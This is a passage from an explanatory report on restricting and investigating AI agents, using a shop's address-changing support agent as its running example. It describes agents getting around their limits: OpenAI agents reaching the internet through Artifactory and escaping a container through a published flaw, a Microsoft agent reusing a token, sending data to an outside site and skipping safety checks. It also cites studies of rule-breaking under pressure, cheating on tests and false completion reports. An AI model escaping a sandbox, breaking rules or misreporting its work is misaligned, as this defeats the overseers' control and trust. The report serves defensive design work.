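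The address service keeps its log on a machine that neither agent can reach. The support agent has no shell and no general database tool, so the shop can use one database and the transcripts to restore almost everything it needs for a replay.

### Tests, alarms and rehearsals

A restriction can pass a test and fail soon afterwards. On 6 July, OpenAI's rebuilt copy of Artifactory rejected three attempts to reach outside addresses. About 35 hours later, agents used it to reach a public website. Anyone who had ruled out internet access because of the three rejections would have been wrong by 8 July.

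The shop's hourly tests only repeat known attempts, so somebody also has to look for new routes. OpenAI is building tools that use its own models to regularly attack its research environments. The shop could do this on a small scale by giving an agent, once a month, a copy of the system and a day to change an address by any means it can find.

Microsoft recently closed two gaps in its Azure SRE Agent, which diagnoses and repairs faults in cloud systems. Hourly tests of a known route would have missed both. The agent could still take an action through one tool after engineers had blocked it in another. An outside tool server could also expand what its tools did after Microsoft had approved the server, and nothing would have detected the change.

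When a limit fails, the investigator needs to know how long it was off. AWS's *AGENTSEC03-BP04 Regular permission audits and access reviews* recommends an immediate alert whenever someone changes an agent's permissions, because a scheduled review might not find the change until weeks or months later. If the shop's hourly login test fails at 2:00 and succeeds at 3:00, the investigator should treat the firewall rule as absent from 2:00 until the repair.

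Somebody also has to act on the alarm. Under OpenAI's new rules, its most serious alerts from chain-of-thought monitoring go to staff on call day and night, who are expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. A similar rule for network alerts would have paused the ExploitGym run on 27 June, when responders confirmed the scanning but let the run continue. The shop would only need to switch off the address tool automatically and have staff make the changes until somebody repairs the limit.

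The shop can rehearse an investigation by having one employee create a wrong address change in a copy of the system and another explain it from the records alone. The first employee should vary the cause and sometimes secretly switch off a limit. Otherwise the investigator may learn to trust the register without checking it. A question from Microsoft's engineers would make a good scoring sheet: for every consequential action, can the platform identify who asked for it, what the agent did and touched, what data it carried, what evidence supported it, and whose authority it used? If the investigator can't answer part of this question, the shop has found a missing record before a real failure.

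### How much companies restrict their agents

AWS's *AGENTSEC03-BP03 Implement least privilege with dynamic boundaries* recommends starting an agent with no permissions and adding only those each task requires. The agent's credentials should expire after 15 to 60 minutes, and a separate ceiling should cap its permissions even if somebody changes its other settings. AWS also recommends checking every quarter for permissions the agent no longer uses.

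Some agents need little more than read access. *How We Learned to Trust an AI Agent to Triage Production Incidents* (Somarouthu, 2026) describes an agent that the team behind Amazon's Kiro uses to investigate alarms in its own service. The agent has read-only access to AWS accounts, and 96.9% of its tool calls only read data. In one case, it posted a diagnosis less than 14 minutes after a night-time alarm and linked each claim to the query behind it.

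A read-only agent can investigate an outage without becoming a possible cause of it. But the 96.9% share of calls that only read comes from a job that consists mostly of reading, and it doesn't measure risk. At that rate, about 6 calls in a 200-call investigation would do something other than read, and those 6 could do most of the damage. Reading can also cause harm if the agent can send what it reads to an outsider.

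Since July, OpenAI has removed Artifactory from its research environment and moved high-risk code into virtual machines. It has also barred high-risk workloads from reaching the open internet, even through another service, and put separate network controls around each sandbox and around the whole cluster. These measures should also help investigators rule out outside activity. But OpenAI says little in its plan about linking each action to one agent or protecting transcripts from the agents that produce them, though gaps in both areas caused much of the difficulty in the inquiry. It also gives no results showing how well the new limits work.

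Restrictions can reduce the need for human approval. Claude Code originally asked its user before it wrote a file, ran a command or used the network. According to Anthropic, users approved about 93% of these requests and paid less attention as they saw more of them. Anthropic then added an operating-system sandbox that lets the agent write inside its workspace but blocks the network by default, and requests fell by 84%.

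If users approve almost everything, an approval is weak evidence that anyone considered the action. It may be stronger evidence when users get fewer requests, though Anthropic doesn't report whether they read the remaining ones more carefully.

### The case for powerful tools

Microsoft's engineers ran their agent in production for a year and concluded that "restriction is only half the answer". An agent that handles faults has to gather evidence, choose between tools and act on what it finds. If a person has to approve every meaningful action, that person is still operating the system. A shell is useful because nobody can predict every command that a fault will require, and an agent with a fixed set of narrow tools would be unable to resolve unusual faults. Designs like CaMeL also leave some tasks unfinished.

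Microsoft's design gives the agent full control inside a small virtual machine and enforces restrictions from outside it. The agent can install software and run any command there, but by default it can't connect to anything outside the machine. When a tool needs a credential, it receives a substitute that is valid for one tool call, one destination, one operation and one use. A proxy at the machine's boundary exchanges the substitute for a short-lived real credential, which never enters the machine.

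This arrangement also helps with diagnosis, because an investigator can match each authenticated request that leaves the machine to a single tool call, even if they can't predict what the agent does inside it. Microsoft gives no figures for how often the controls fail, and the engineers are still deciding which changes the agent may make without approval. For now, the agent can read freely, needs approval to change anything, and can't delete.

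A shell is probably worth the extra difficulty in diagnosing failures for an agent that repairs servers or writes code. The shop's support agent only has to look up orders and change addresses, so a shell would add many possible causes of failure and almost no benefit.

### When a limit makes the task impossible

On 8 May 2026, during training, an OpenAI agent received a spreadsheet task that referred to files on Google Drive. It couldn't open them because it had no internet access. OpenAI hadn't meant to set an impossible task. The agent reasoned at length about how to get the files, then tried and failed to make Artifactory fetch outside material for it. Four days later, another agent that couldn't reach a file it needed left a note in Artifactory asking other agents to upload it.

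The network block worked on 8 May, but it also gave the agent a reason to look for a way around it. Three of the four incidents that changed Microsoft's design began with something missing too:

- **An expired token.** The agent read the source code of its own program, rebuilt the login process and asked a researcher to complete it. It then saved the new token for later.
- **No tool for reading images.** The agent uploaded a test screenshot to a free text-recognition website.
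- **An unavailable logging service.** The agent had to make five safety checks before shutting down a virtual machine, but the service failed after the third. It remembered a similar case where the shutdown had been safe, and went ahead.

Pressure to finish makes such workarounds more common. In *Unfinished-Bench*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) gave 12 open models office tasks that they could complete only by breaking a rule, such as paying an invoice that lacked a second signature. When the rule was in an internal document, the models broke it in 32.2% of runs. When the researchers told them to see the task through, and sent them back to work if they stopped, the figure rose to 43.6%. In 98.3% of the violations under pressure, the agent had displayed the rule before it used any work tool. The most common method was to use an emergency procedure after the normal one was blocked.

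Those agents had nobody to ask, because the approvers were away and no tool could send them a request. *Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure* (2026) reports that an agent that could not complete its task without breaking a rule broke it under time pressure, but refused the same task when there was no time pressure. An instruction such as "never leave a customer's request unfinished" could therefore make the shop's limits less reliable.

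Limits that block ordinary tasks also make refusals weaker evidence of an attack. In the earlier example, a refusal in the log meant that a prompt injection was about 94% likely, because only 2% of misreadings led to a refusal. If badly chosen limits raise that 2% to 20%, the probability of an injection falls to about 62%.

### Letting agents report that they are stuck

Agents often have enough information to know that they should stop. *Knowing When to Stop* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) added obstacles to solvable programming tasks, such as a source folder that the agent couldn't edit. When an obstacle required outside help, the agent gathered enough evidence to show that it needed help in 98.6% of runs, yet in about a third it continued until it ran out of steps. All the undesirable requests the researchers detected, such as guessing passwords or disabling tests, came after the agent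 had gathered that evidence.

The researchers then gave the agents a tool for handing the problem to a person. The share of runs that used up all their steps fell from 34.0% to 6.7%, and the share in which an agent made an undesirable request after it had sufficient evidence fell from 3.89% to 0.68%. But some agents gave up on problems that another try would have solved, and 35.7% of the handoff reports only partly described the agent's progress and what it had tested. Qwen3-Coder-30B rarely used the tool. It did better when a program outside the agent detected the obstacle and prompted the model to review what it could still do.

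*ImpossibleBench* (2025) gives agents programming tasks whose tests contradict the instructions, so an agent can pass only by cheating. An option to ask for human help reduced cheating from 54% to 9% for GPT-5 and from 49% to 12% for o3, but had little effect on Claude Opus 4.1. These are older models, so the shop would have to test this option with its own models.

The wording probably matters, since many developers train or instruct agents to finish their tasks. *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?* (2026) includes a policy for the agent with the sentence "Escalating a task is not considered failing to complete it." The shop could use similar wording for a tool that records the order, the action the agent attempted and the check that blocked it.

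The shop shouldn't rely only on the agent to report the problem. *The Unreliable Progress Bar* (2026) found that false reports of completed work rose from 6.2% to 64.4% when researchers took away a tool the agent needed and also assigned the unfinished step to another system. Because they made both changes together, the effect of losing the tool alone is unknown. The shop's program can also count refusals and stop a conversation after, say, three. Before launch, the shop can test each common type of request with all the limits on to find tasks that its rules make impossible.

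The agent's permissions should never be widened automatically in response to a report. AWS warns against granting more access after each error without asking whether the agent should have it, because those grants accumulate and nobody withdraws them. Staff should also be careful with the text of a report, since a customer's message could contain an argument planted to get a limit lifted.

### Reassessing limits as models improve

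The probability that a limit fails depends partly on the model it restricts. Anthropic observes that more capable models make fewer mistakes but are better at finding unexpected routes to a goal, often around restrictions that nobody thought to write down. A more capable model may therefore misread fewer requests at the shop but make some of the shop's limits less reliable. AWS recommends repeating tests after changes to the model, the prompts or the tools.

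A limit can also weaken without anyone changing it. On 19 July, OpenAI's agents noticed that the operating system under their container had a recently published flaw. They downloaded code that exploited the flaw, adapted it to the machine and gained full control. The container's settings had not changed, but it had become easier to escape once someone published that code. The shop's register should therefore require a new check after a relevant flaw becomes public, as well as after a change of model.

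A new failure may also cast doubt on an old investigation. Suppose the shop investigated a wrong address in the spring and ruled out the returns agent because its key couldn't change addresses. In the autumn the shop adopts a better model, and in a test the agent changes an address anyway by using an old bulk-import function. The shop then has to decide whether to reopen the spring case.

The old conclusion stands if the function was missing in the spring and an engineer added it in the summer. The shop can check this only if it kept dated copies of its configuration.

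If the function was already there, the shop needs to know whether the spring model could have found it. If the developer still offers that model, the engineers can run it 100 times against the spring configuration. If it gets through 20 times, the rule's failure rate was more like 20% than 1%, and the probability that the returns agent made the change rises from 0.4% to about 7%. If it never gets through, the failure rate was probably below 3%, and the probability that the agent made the change stays at about 1% or less. The test is fairest if the agent has the same kind of task as in the spring, because an agent told to look for a way in will try harder than one doing ordinary work.

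If the developer has withdrawn the old model, the shop should mark the conclusion as uncertain. But some old conclusions don't depend on the limit. If the spring investigator also found the message that misled the support agent and the tool call that applied it, the evidence against the support agent is still strong despite the gap in the rule.
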